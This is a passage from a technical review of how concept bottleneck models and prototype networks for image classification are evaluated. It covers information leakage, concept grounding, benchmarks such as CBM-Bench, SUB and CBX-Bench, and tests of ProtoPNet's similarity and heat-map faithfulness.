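| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The "bypass gap" is the difference between the first two columns. CEM's gap is 7.2 points with species labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. A probe on CEM's vectors recovers nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the vectors contain the missing information.

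A standard CBM has no side channel, so its gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points need a different explanation. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the CBM's head was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterwards. The CBM's gaps therefore show roughly how far a probe can fall short for technical reasons. A similar effect could explain part of CEM's 7.2-point gap, but hardly the 15.3-point gap.

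Rounding the scores of the CEM trained on per-image labels reduces the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%, close to the reference of 37.5%. Much of the species information in these scores was therefore leakage through their exact values. For the CEM trained on species labels, rounding makes almost no difference, and a hard bottleneck would not remove the species information, because the 112 yes-or-no values already identify the species.

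Saralajew and colleagues rounded CEM's concept scores for each image and found the species whose concept labels matched them best. On average, the best match differed from the rounded scores in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, and it was the correct species for 70.5% of the images. But for about one image in five, a user who matched the scores to a species this way would get a different species from the one CEM predicted.

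### Restricting each score to a small patch

Concept scores can also contain information about the species without any bypass. To find out how this happens, Saralajew and colleagues built a model with four steps:

1. A backbone turns the photograph into a feature map.
2. A separate projection for each concept turns every cell of the map into a vector for that concept.
3. The concept's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of these vectors and a learned concept vector, much as in a ProtoPNet with one prototype per concept.
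4. After training on concept labels, the researchers freeze the scores and train a linear probe to predict the species from them.

The main experiment varies how much of the photograph each cell can depend on. In a ResNet-50, each cell can depend on most or all of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. These are ResNet-50s changed so that each cell depends only on a square patch with sides of 33, 17 or 9 pixels. The largest patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

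All the models in the next table learned from species labels and cropped photographs. Most concept labels are "no", so AUC measures concept quality better than accuracy does.

| Backbone | Projections | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 92.9 | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 83.2 | 42.8% |
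| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 80.0 | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 74.0 | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 72.4 | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 84.0 | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 70.5 | 20.6% |

As the patch shrinks, the probe's accuracy falls from 72% to 43%, then 32%, then 16%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch.

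That information may be legitimate. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines it. For some concepts, this region is the whole image. CUB's concepts include the bird's size and overall shape, which no 33-pixel patch can show, and a wing pattern may extend beyond one patch. The falling AUC shows that the BagNets recognise concepts less well, so part of the drop in species accuracy must come from losing legitimate evidence.

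BagNets differ from a ResNet-50 in more than patch size. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the network's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters and changed how quickly it reduces the image's resolution. BagNets with smaller patches are also weaker image classifiers in general. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 87.6% of images with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the backbone may change several things at once. It is credible that smaller patches lower accuracy, but the 29-point drop from the ResNet-50 to the BagNet with the largest patches does not measure the effect of patch size alone.

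Saralajew and colleagues also point out that the 33-pixel model's 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, and take this as a sign that its scores contain about as much species information as the concepts. This is weak evidence, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels, while the reference uses per-image labels. The same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%. They count both of the model's results as within the band, although the two are 18 points apart.

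The effect of joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone stays the same. Training the 33-pixel model on the species as well made its scores better at identifying the species (the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%) but worse at representing the concepts they are named after (concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%). The researchers tested this only on the 33-pixel BagNet, so the effect on a ResNet-50 could be larger or smaller.

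Sharing one projection among all concepts was expected to be another way for species information to enter the scores, but it reduced the probe's accuracy on both backbones. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to cosine similarity. A single vector can be close to two concept vectors only if those two are close to each other, so a shared projection cannot easily score both a wing's colour and its pattern highly. This explains why the model needs separate projections, but it leaves open whether sharing adds species information in an ordinary CBM, which does not use cosine similarity.

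An ordinary CBM computes each concept score as a dot product, which depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. In a separate experiment, these lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Removing their influence reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that length carries information about the species. But this model also used one shared vector for all concepts, so the conflict between concepts under cosine similarity may have caused much of the drop.

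### The bird's head stands in for other parts

A BagNet score comes from one identifiable patch, so researchers can check whether that patch is in the right place. Saralajew and colleagues adapted a test from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which compares the location of a concept's strongest response with CUB's body-part keypoints. They counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint. They tested only concepts that were present, that the model had predicted and whose keypoint was visible.

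| Part | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly depended on patches of the bird's head. The head is a good clue to the species, so a patch of it can predict even the colour of the tail. Training never used the keypoints and did nothing to discourage this.

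Per-image labels made the results more balanced but did not solve the problem. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts that describe the same attribute on different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other. The patch was closer to the right part in 56.9% of cases with per-image labels and 51.9% with species labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

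The figures for tails and legs may look worse than they should, because a keypoint is a single point and a patch showing the far end of a long tail can be more than 34 pixels away from it. This cannot explain the differences between the two columns, however, because both use the same keypoints and architecture.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* supports the finding on a stronger backbone, CLIP's ViT-L/14. It trains a concept model on annotated regions so that each concept's heat map peaks in the right place. On CUB, 98.4% of concepts passed the paper's lenient localization test. Removing the losses that use the regions cut this to 17.8% but barely changed species accuracy, which went from 85.9% to 86.2%. The stable accuracy is more important than the 98.4%, which is unsurprising for a model trained on the same kind of annotation as the test uses. On five other datasets, removing these losses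 lowered the localization score by 35 to 66 points and changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The ablation used one run per setting, but localization differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

### Blurring the evidence

The patch test does not work for CEM because CEM's features depend on the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score dropped. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts.

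| Measure | 33-pixel BagNet model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Drop when the right part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Difference from blurring a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Difference from blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The drops of 0.437 and 0.034 are on different scales, and halving the first would not make them comparable. CEM's scores are probabilities, which change little with the logit when they are close to 1. If a concept's logit falls from 5 to 3, its probability drops by only 0.04, but the same fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. CEM's concept predictor may therefore respond to the blurring more than the displayed scores suggest.

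The comparisons within each model are more informative. For CEM, blurring the right part lowered the score by almost the same amount as blurring an unrelated one. Blurring the right part also changed CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the scores alone would do little to explain why. The table does not include how often the prediction changed when other areas were blurred, so some of these changes may be a general effect of damaging the image.

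The BagNet model responded more strongly to the right part, but mainly when that part was the head. Blurring a part lowered the scores of its concepts by an average of 0.755 for the head and 0.135 for other parts. This matches the patch test results.

Other researchers had found similar insensitivity. Raman and colleagues proposed masking either the region a concept refers to or the region of an unrelated concept. According to Saralajew and colleagues, neither mask changes the concept accuracy of CEM or ProbCBM on CUB by more than 3.5 points. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents example heat maps for models built without concept labels, and these mostly fall on irrelevant regions or cover several parts.

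### What a point or two on CUB is worth

The audit covers only CUB, whose species labels make shortcuts unusually easy. The knee x-rays have concept labels for each image, so a model cannot get all the labels right just by predicting the grade. Saralajew and colleagues do not offer their figures as estimates for other datasets.

They also accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete, as it is on CUB. CEM's bypass gap is therefore a fault only if it stops corrections from working as intended, which the audit did not test. A "wing colour" score that depends on the bird's head is harder to defend, because a user who checks the wing and corrects the score is not correcting the evidence the model used.

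Small differences between models can also be due to chance. Across training runs, the species error of Koh and colleagues' joint model varied by ±0.6 points (two standard deviations), and that of their independent model by ±1.2 points. Bird experts who checked all of CUB also found that 494 photographs, about 4% of the dataset, had the wrong species label. These errors affect every model, so they matter less for rankings than for absolute accuracy.

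Differences in species accuracy that are larger than chance can still be misleading. When trained on species labels, CEM was 4.3 points more accurate than the CBM. But the species accuracy that their displayed scores supported differed by only 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. When trained on per-image labels, CEM led by 9.3 points, but its displayed scores supported a species accuracy 5.0 points lower than the CBM's did. Ranking the models by species accuracy would put CEM first in both cases, but a user who relies on the displayed scores would have no clear reason to prefer either model in the first case and would be better off with the CBM in the second.

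## Scoring concept models on more than accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues needed several tests to show that a model's species accuracy is a poor guide to its concept scores. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are meant to make such tests routine. The broadest is CBM-Bench, in which Alshami and colleagues compare models on leakage, grounding and other properties. They found that models with almost the same accuracy on birds can be more than 60 points apart on another dataset. But some of the new scores are also flawed. The leakage score can stay low even when the concept layer carries a lot of extra information, and the grounding score depends heavily on how one draws the heat maps.

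### Six models on one backbone

Alshami and colleagues trained six concept models on a ResNet-50, three times each. The autoregressive model and two versions of the SCBM pass hard scores to the head. One SCBM version has a separate covariance matrix for each image, and the other uses a single matrix for all images. The other three models, an ordinary CBM, CEM and MCBM, are soft. MCBM is a 2026 design that adds noise to each concept's representation during training. Besides CUB, the benchmark uses two datasets whose concepts are parts of objects, PartImageNet (158 classes, 40 concepts) and Pascal-Part (20 classes, 89 concepts). The table shows class accuracy.

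| Model | Scores | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| SCBM, matrix per image | Hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| SCBM, single matrix | Hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Ordinary CBM | Soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | Soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| MCBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | – | 73% | 77% | 89% |

On CUB, the models' accuracies are all within four points of one another and far above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues got from the true per-image concepts. Rounding lowers accuracy only slightly there because the species-level concept labels distinguish every species.

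The hard models collapse on PartImageNet because of its concept list. The 40 concepts name the parts of 11 kinds of object, such as "quadruped head" or "car body". They can separate a quadruped from a car, but all quadrupeds share the same four concepts. If the concepts revealed only the kind of object, and all classes were equally common, the best strategy would get 11 of the 158 classes right, or 7%. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concept labels, and it reached about 12%.

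Concept accuracy does not reveal this problem, since every model scores 98% or 99% on PartImageNet. Those scores are also less impressive than they sound, because only about 8% of the concept labels in the training images are positive, so a model that always predicted "no" would score about 92%. On CUB, MCBM has the highest species accuracy but a concept accuracy of only 72%, which is worse than always predicting "no".

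Pascal-Part has more than four concepts per class, so a short concept list is less likely to explain the hard models' results there. Both SCBMs reach 96% concept accuracy on this dataset, but their class accuracies differ by 18 points. This suggests that hard models are difficult to train, a problem Alshami and colleagues also mention.

### Leakage spread over many scores

If the true PartImageNet concepts support only 12% accuracy, the soft models' 71% to 75% must come mostly from information that the concepts do not express. Yet the leakage scores are lower than this gap would suggest. Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much extra information the soft models can carry. This is hard to believe given the class accuracies, and the way the score works better explains the low values.

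CBM-Bench measures leakage with the concepts-task score of Parisini and colleagues, averaged over all concepts. This score divides the extra information one concept carries about the label by the label's entropy, which is about 7.3 bits for 158 equally common classes. If each of the 40 concept scores carries 0.09 bits of extra information about the class, the average leakage score is only 0.09 / 7.3, or about 0.01. But if the extra information in different concept scores does not overlap, together they carry 3.6 bits, about half of what is needed to identify the class.

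The average leakage score can even be zero when the scores together determine the label. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives "fur" and "tail" scores of either 0.92 or 0.88, each equally often for both species. The two scores are always equal for cats and always different for dogs. Neither score alone helps predict the species, so both have a leakage score of 0, but comparing them identifies every animal. A linear head could not use this pattern. CEM and MCBM have linear heads in this benchmark, so the more likely explanation for them is small amounts of information spread over many scores.

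*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* avoids both problems by treating all concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts c, minus the uncertainty given both c and the predicted scores ĉ. In the cat and dog example, it equals the full entropy of the label. The two entropies are hard to estimate when there are many concepts. A simpler check for the ordinary CBM would be to round its scores and retrain the head. If accuracy fell towards 12%, the missing information must have been in the scores' exact values.

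### Grounding depends on the heat map

To measure grounding, CBM-Bench uses the energy pointing game. An attribution method first produces a map A of how much each pixel contributed to a concept score. The result is the share of the positive contributions A⁺ that falls inside the annotated region:

EPG = (sum of A⁺ inside the region) / (sum of A⁺ over the whole image)

Alshami and colleagues tried three attribution methods. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from the backbone's feature map, Input×Gradient works pixel by pixel, and Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map with a fine one. The table shows the results on CUB.

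| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
| SCBM, matrix per image | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| SCBM, single matrix | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |
| Ordinary CBM | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| CEM | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| MCBM | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |

The choice of attribution method changes the scores more than the choice of model does. It also changes the models' ranking. MCBM comes last with both versions of Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, which would be 1 if they ranked the models identically, is −0.03 on CUB, −0.37 on Pascal-Part and 0.54 on PartImageNet.

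All three methods give low scores on the two datasets with part annotations. For comparison, a map spread evenly over the image would score the annotated region's share of the image area. Averaged over concepts, that share is about 7% for the PartImageNet training images and 5% for Pascal-Part. With Grad-CAM, the models score 11% to 17% on PartImageNet, so their maps favour the right part. On Pascal-Part they score 6% to 7%, barely better than an even spread.

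Some of this is due to the heat maps' coarse resolution. On a ResNet-50's usual 7 by 7 grid, one cell covers 2% of the image, while a right eye in Pascal-Part covers 0.28% on average, so even a map concentrated entirely on the correct cell would score at most about 14%. For CUB, Alshami and colleagues list the region sizes of whole birds, so the CUB scores probably measure whether a map falls on the bird, not whether "wing colour" depends on the wing.

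Another measure, semantic coherence, needs no annotated regions. It uses DINOv2, a separate vision network, to represent the highlighted area in each image as a vector, then averages the cosine similarity between images with the same concept. Scores ranged from 34% to 52%. Alshami and colleagues recognise that a model that always highlights the whole bird would be coherent even though it failed to locate the concept correctly.

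### Changing one attribute of a bird

A more direct test of grounding is to change a concept in the image and check whether the model's score for that concept changes accordingly. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 generated images of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to ignore this kind of request and draw an ordinary blue jay, so *SUB* generates two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, it averages the two wherever the generator's predictions are similar, then gradually lets the images diverge.

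The researchers used a vision-language model to check the results and kept the best 50 of 500 images for each combination of species and attribute. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, leaving 33 species and 32 new attributes. Concept models trained on the standard 112 concepts can be tested on 17 of these attributes.

SUB reports how often a model predicts the new attribute (S⁺) and how often it correctly leaves out the old one (S⁻). The table shows 100 − S⁻ instead of S⁻, so both columns give the percentage of "yes" answers.

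| Model | Tested by | Predicts the new attribute | Still predicts the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Bader and colleagues | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| CBM, joint | Bader and colleagues | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CEM | Bader and colleagues | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary CBM | Alshami and colleagues | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| CEM | Alshami and colleagues | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Autoregressive | Alshami and colleagues | 33.9% | 49.8% |
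| People | Bader and colleagues | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model's S⁺ is below 50%, the score expected from a coin flip. This comparison is weak because a model that rarely answers "yes" will also have a low S⁺. One CBM with a separate network for each concept scored 0.4% on S⁺ and 100% on S⁻. Comparing S⁺ with S⁻ is more informative, since a model that could not distinguish the attributes would predict both about equally often. All six models in CBM-Bench predict the old attribute more often than the new one, as expected if they recognise the species and fill in its usual concepts.

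The two papers disagree about CEM. The version Bader and colleagues tested matched only 81.3% of the concept labels on ordinary CUB photographs, compared with 96% in CBM-Bench. Their version may have learned the species' standard concepts less well and so relied on them less.

Vision-language models, which had to choose one attribute from each group, did somewhat better. They picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases and the old one in 18% to 27%. The high human scores show that the edits are visible, but some of the models' errors may come from the artificial look of the images. Testing the same models on unedited synthetic birds would separate the effect of the artificial look from the effect of the edits.

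### A risk score without interventions

CBM-Bench also measures purity, or whether each true concept c corresponds to just one predicted concept ĉ. It starts from the variation of information, which is zero when each of the two determines the other:

VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c)

agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, averaged over the true concepts. Hard models score higher, but part of their lead may come from the formula. Suppose two unrelated concepts each appear in 8% of images, and a hard model and a soft model both predict them perfectly. The hard model's best agreement is 1 and its second-best is 0.55, so its purity is 0.45. If each of the soft model's scores also varies by one bit among images with the same concept value, its agreements are 0.50 and 0.36, so its purity is 0.14. Rounding the soft scores before calculating purity would remove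 this difference, but Alshami and colleagues do not mention doing so.

Completeness has a similar problem, because the score depends on the model's starting accuracy. The benchmark removes concepts one at a time, starting with those that most affect the correct class's logit, and measures the area under the accuracy curve. A small area is meant to show that the prediction depends on a few important concepts. On PartImageNet, the autoregressive model has an area of 0.010 and the ordinary CBM 0.062, but the autoregressive model starts from only 9% accuracy. Dividing each area by the model's starting accuracy gives 0.11 and 0.09, which reverses the order. CEM remains the exception on all three datasets. It keeps much of its accuracy as concepts are removed, with a corrected area of 0.64 on CUB.

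Alshami and colleagues combine three of the measures into an "intervention risk":

risk = leakage + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard models carry less risk but are often less accurate. They describe the score as a heuristic, weight its three terms equally because all lie between 0 and 1, and suggest that users set their own weights in advance. But equal ranges do not give the terms equal influence. On CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers the ordinary CBM's risk by 0.37, while the EPG scores of any two models differ by at most 0.16 when both are measured with the same method. The leakage and purity measures also favour rounded scores, partly because of how they are defined. Most importantly, Alshami and colleagues did not run any interventions to check whether a model with a higher risk responds worse to corrections.

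### Robots and Sudoku boards with known rules

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) simulated interventions on artificial data for which they knew the true concepts and the rule linking them to the label. With this knowledge, researchers can work out whether a failure comes from the data or from the model's design. In one benchmark, a model must tell two kinds of cartoon robot apart by their body parts.

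The study compared concept lists made in different ways. The "oracle" list contains the concepts in the rule. The "discovered" list contains what annotators would find in a limited sample, with only six of the ten foot shapes. A third list has the discovered concepts, labelled by CLIP. The simulated user corrected concepts for the robots whose predictions seemed likely to change as a result. An ordinary network without help reached 88%.

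| Concept list for the CBM | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Corrections by an 80% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |

With the oracle list, perfect corrections put the CBM about four points ahead of the ordinary network. The 80% accurate expert did best when correcting one concept per robot, but the CBM still reached only 88.6%, about level with the unaided network. This kind of decision support therefore depends on the user being right more than 80% of the time.

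The discovered list fails because it omits a foot shape that 40% of the robots in the test set have, and no correction can supply it. After perfect corrections, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM, an energy-based design, can all pass on information from outside the concept list, but because of their designs, none beat the ordinary network after corrections on the discovered list. CEM's vectors contained the unfamiliar foot shapes, but in a form its head had not learned to use. ProbCBM's anchor points for "present" and "absent" were almost identical for concepts it could not detect, so correcting those concepts added little. ECBM became eight points more accurate when the researchers removed concept learning from its training, so learning the incomplete list had made its features worse.

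True corrections made the CBM much less accurate when CLIP had supplied the labels. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the CBM's concept scores with the yes-or-no answers those scores implied, which removed only the exact values. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for true corrections. They attribute the loss to leakage, though part of it might also come from the replacement values, because this type of model receives an unusually high or low score for each corrected concept. In a single run on 25 CUB species, correcting every concept also reduced a label-free model's accuracy, from 84.8% to 44.5%.

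These experiments show two more problems with the concepts-task leakage score. On the discovered list, ECBM scored 0.002, nearly perfect, because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concept scores. The ordinary CBM scored 0.052, although replacing its concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers did not change its accuracy. The leakage score measures the information in the concept predictions, whether or not the model uses it.

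An intervener's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much its corrections help. A language model and the simulated expert both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but on the oracle and discovered lists the model achieved only 11% of the possible gain, while the expert achieved 42%. The model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

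In the other benchmark, models judge whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A model may leave uncertain boards to a person but has to be 99% accurate on the rest. The CBM handled 79.8% of the boards without help and an ordinary network only 2.6%. This comparison favours the CBM, which learned from 27 extra labels per board and had a network that already grouped the digits by row, column and block. The ordinary network had neither, so the gap does not measure the benefit of the bottleneck alone.

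### Mixed concepts in models without labels

Models built without concept labels have no true concepts to compare with, so CBM-Bench tests whether each learned concept stands for one thing or mixes several. It compares five such models, including Discover-then-Name. Each keeps its original backbone, ranging from a ResNet-50 to CLIP's ViT-L/14, so differences between the models cannot be attributed to the concept methods alone.

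An existing measure, concept polysemantic entropy, uses a vision-language model to describe the regions that activate a concept most. More varied descriptions give higher entropy. By this measure, CFM and MSAE, two models with sparse autoencoders that learn nested groups of features, have some of the most mixed concepts. Alshami and colleagues propose a visual score that clusters the DINOv2 features of such regions and counts the concepts that split into clearly separate clusters. CFM and MSAE have the least mixed concepts on this score.

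Alshami and colleagues prefer their own score, partly because it agrees with user studies by the models' developers. Two of the team helped to develop CFM, so independent evidence matters. They also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The visual score's correlation with these judgements was 0.513 (p = 0.023), and the entropy measure's was 0.175 (p = 0.002). These figures cannot come from the same number of observations, because the stronger correlation would then have the smaller p-value. With 60 concepts, the p-values would be about 0.00003 and 0.18. The correlations favour the visual score, but the analysis needs correcting before it can establish which score is better.

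### Asking people which explanation is better

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) starts from human preferences instead. For 300 images, participants compared explanations from two models at a time, each showing up to five concepts, and chose the more useful one or called it a tie. The models were the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite. Three people judged each pair. They all agreed in only 31.4% of cases, and in 12.1% there was no majority.

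To avoid repeating the study for every new model, Karadag and colleagues have five vision-language models rate each explanation from 1 to 9 and add up the ratings. Where people had a clear preference, the totals matched it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all three people agreed, the match rate was 83.3%. Asking the same models to compare two explanations directly worked less well, because swapping the order of the explanations changed between 17% and 33% of the answers.

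The 70.7% is probably slightly optimistic because Karadag and colleagues chose this council from 21 combinations of judges and rating scales using the same human answers used to score it, much like choosing a checkpoint on the test images. Its advantage over the best single judge, which reached 63.3%, depends on how one counts ties. A single judge often gives two explanations the same rating, which counts as an error when people had a preference. The council sums five ratings, so it ties less often. With human ties included, the council reached 56.9% and the best single judge 57.5%.

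The resulting ranking differs sharply from the ranking by accuracy. On CUB, CBM-Suite is the most accurate model at 86.7% but scores 0.49 out of 1 for its explanations, while VLG-CBM scores 0.59 with 75.8% accuracy. However, the people and the judges saw only the image, the classes and the listed concepts, so they could reward a plausible phrase even if the model's score for it responded to something else in the image. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

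CaBM, which classifies images through written captions, ranks first on CUB with a score of 0.71. Three of the five researchers behind CBX-Bench also developed CaBM. The human comparisons did not include CaBM, so its lead depends entirely on the automated judges, which may rate concepts taken from fluent captions more highly than people would.

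## Testing whether prototypes show what the model uses

ProtoPNet explains a prediction with pairs of image patches that it scores as similar. These pairs help a user only if the patches also look similar to people and the highlighted patch is the part of the image that produced the score. Since 2021, researchers have tested both conditions and found that neither holds reliably. Some of the tests also have faults. In one benchmark, ProtoPNet's correctness score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 after researchers corrected a coding error and drew its explanations differently.

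### Similar to the model but not to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet should score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They tested each direction in a separate experiment on CUB.

The "Head on Stomach" experiment tested whether patches that ProtoPNet finds similar also look similar to people. The researchers took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, by maximising:

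(mean similarity at the new place) − (mean similarity at the original place)

No colour value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change too small for people to see. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had for the head. The model still predicted the right species.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried it on the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The rate for any single prototype cannot be higher.

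Carefully designed noise can fool ordinary networks too, so the weakness probably lies in the backbone rather than the prototype layer. Training on such noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18.

The second experiment tested the opposite direction with JPEG compression, a more realistic disturbance. The researchers strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. They tested the models on images compressed in the same way and on the original images. The last column shows models trained on randomly compressed images of all species.

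| Backbone | Test images compressed as in training | Original test images | Original test images, random compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than 30 points on images that look almost the same to people. With a ResNet-18, the 80.2% accuracy is also higher than the 75.8% of a model trained and tested on unaltered images, probably because compression revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. The explanations showed only matching patches of birds, so they gave no sign of this. In the examples Hoffmann and colleagues print, the similarity of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression, and other prototypes then matched better. They do not report an average drop, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

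Random compression during training largely solved the accuracy problem and made the similarities more stable, though not completely. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not reject prototype models. They consider the problem more serious in medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice an implausible match than in a photograph of a bird.

### From a grid cell to the wrong pixels

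ProtoPNet's heat map can highlight the wrong part of a photograph even when the match is sensible. The map treats each cell as a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which assumes that the cell depends on the pixels at the same position.

Carmichael and colleagues point out that nothing in the calculation guarantees this. Swapping the rows and columns of the feature map would not change any prototype's highest similarity, because max pooling ignores position, so the prediction would stay the same. But the heat map would highlight a different part of the bird.

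In most of the backbones that earlier papers used, each grid cell can depend on the entire image. VGG-19 had the smallest average, with each cell depending on about 70% of the image, while ProtoPNet's box usually marks only a small part. Carmichael and colleagues add that smooth enlargement makes a coarse grid look as if it had been calculated pixel by pixel. The box can also stretch across much of the image if several distant cells have almost the same similarity.

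PixPNet, their alternative, works out exactly which pixels each cell depends on and highlights them, so nothing outside the highlighted region can have affected the match. It also uses backbones in which these regions are small, which restricts the choice of backbone.

A cell that can depend on the whole image may in practice depend mostly on nearby pixels. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how far the rest of the image matters:

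1. For each CUB test image, they find the prototype with the highest similarity and draw the smallest box around the top 10% of its heat map.
2. They change only pixels outside the box, searching for the changes that lower the prototype's similarity most.
3. They compare the model's output before and after.

If the box contained everything the match depended on, nothing would change. To measure how far the box moves, they use:

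location change = 1 − (area inside both boxes) / (area inside either box)

For example, if the old and new boxes each measure 80 by 80 pixels and overlap by half, they share 3,200 of the 9,600 pixels they cover together, and the location change is 0.67. The benchmark also records the relative drop in similarity, which is 0.75 if it falls from 4 to 1. Two further measures are the number of prototypes of other species that overtake the original one and the amount of accuracy the model loses.

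To reduce misalignment, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice. The second time, they mask everything outside the area where a chosen prototype responds most. A loss then penalises the difference between the prototype's two similarity maps, s and s̄:

L_align = ‖s − s̄‖

They also cover parts of half the training images with one to six rectangles of grey or noise, so that the model learns to classify from local evidence. They report that these changes reduce misalignment in existing prototype models. However, they compare each original model with the best of its repaired variants, which favours the repair. The loss also trains the model on nearly the same property the benchmark measures, so a better score does not show that people understand the prototypes better.

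### Whether a prototype keeps to one body part

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use CUB's keypoints to check whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. They centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on the peak of the prototype's heat map and list the keypoints inside it. A prototype is consistent if the box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test images of its species. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

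For the stability score, they add random noise to the images and make the lists again. The score is the percentage of images in which a prototype's list stays exactly the same, averaged over all prototypes. Here is an invented example for one prototype and five test images:

| Image | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, forehead | Beak, forehead |
| 2 | Beak, throat | Beak |
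| 3 | Beak | Beak |
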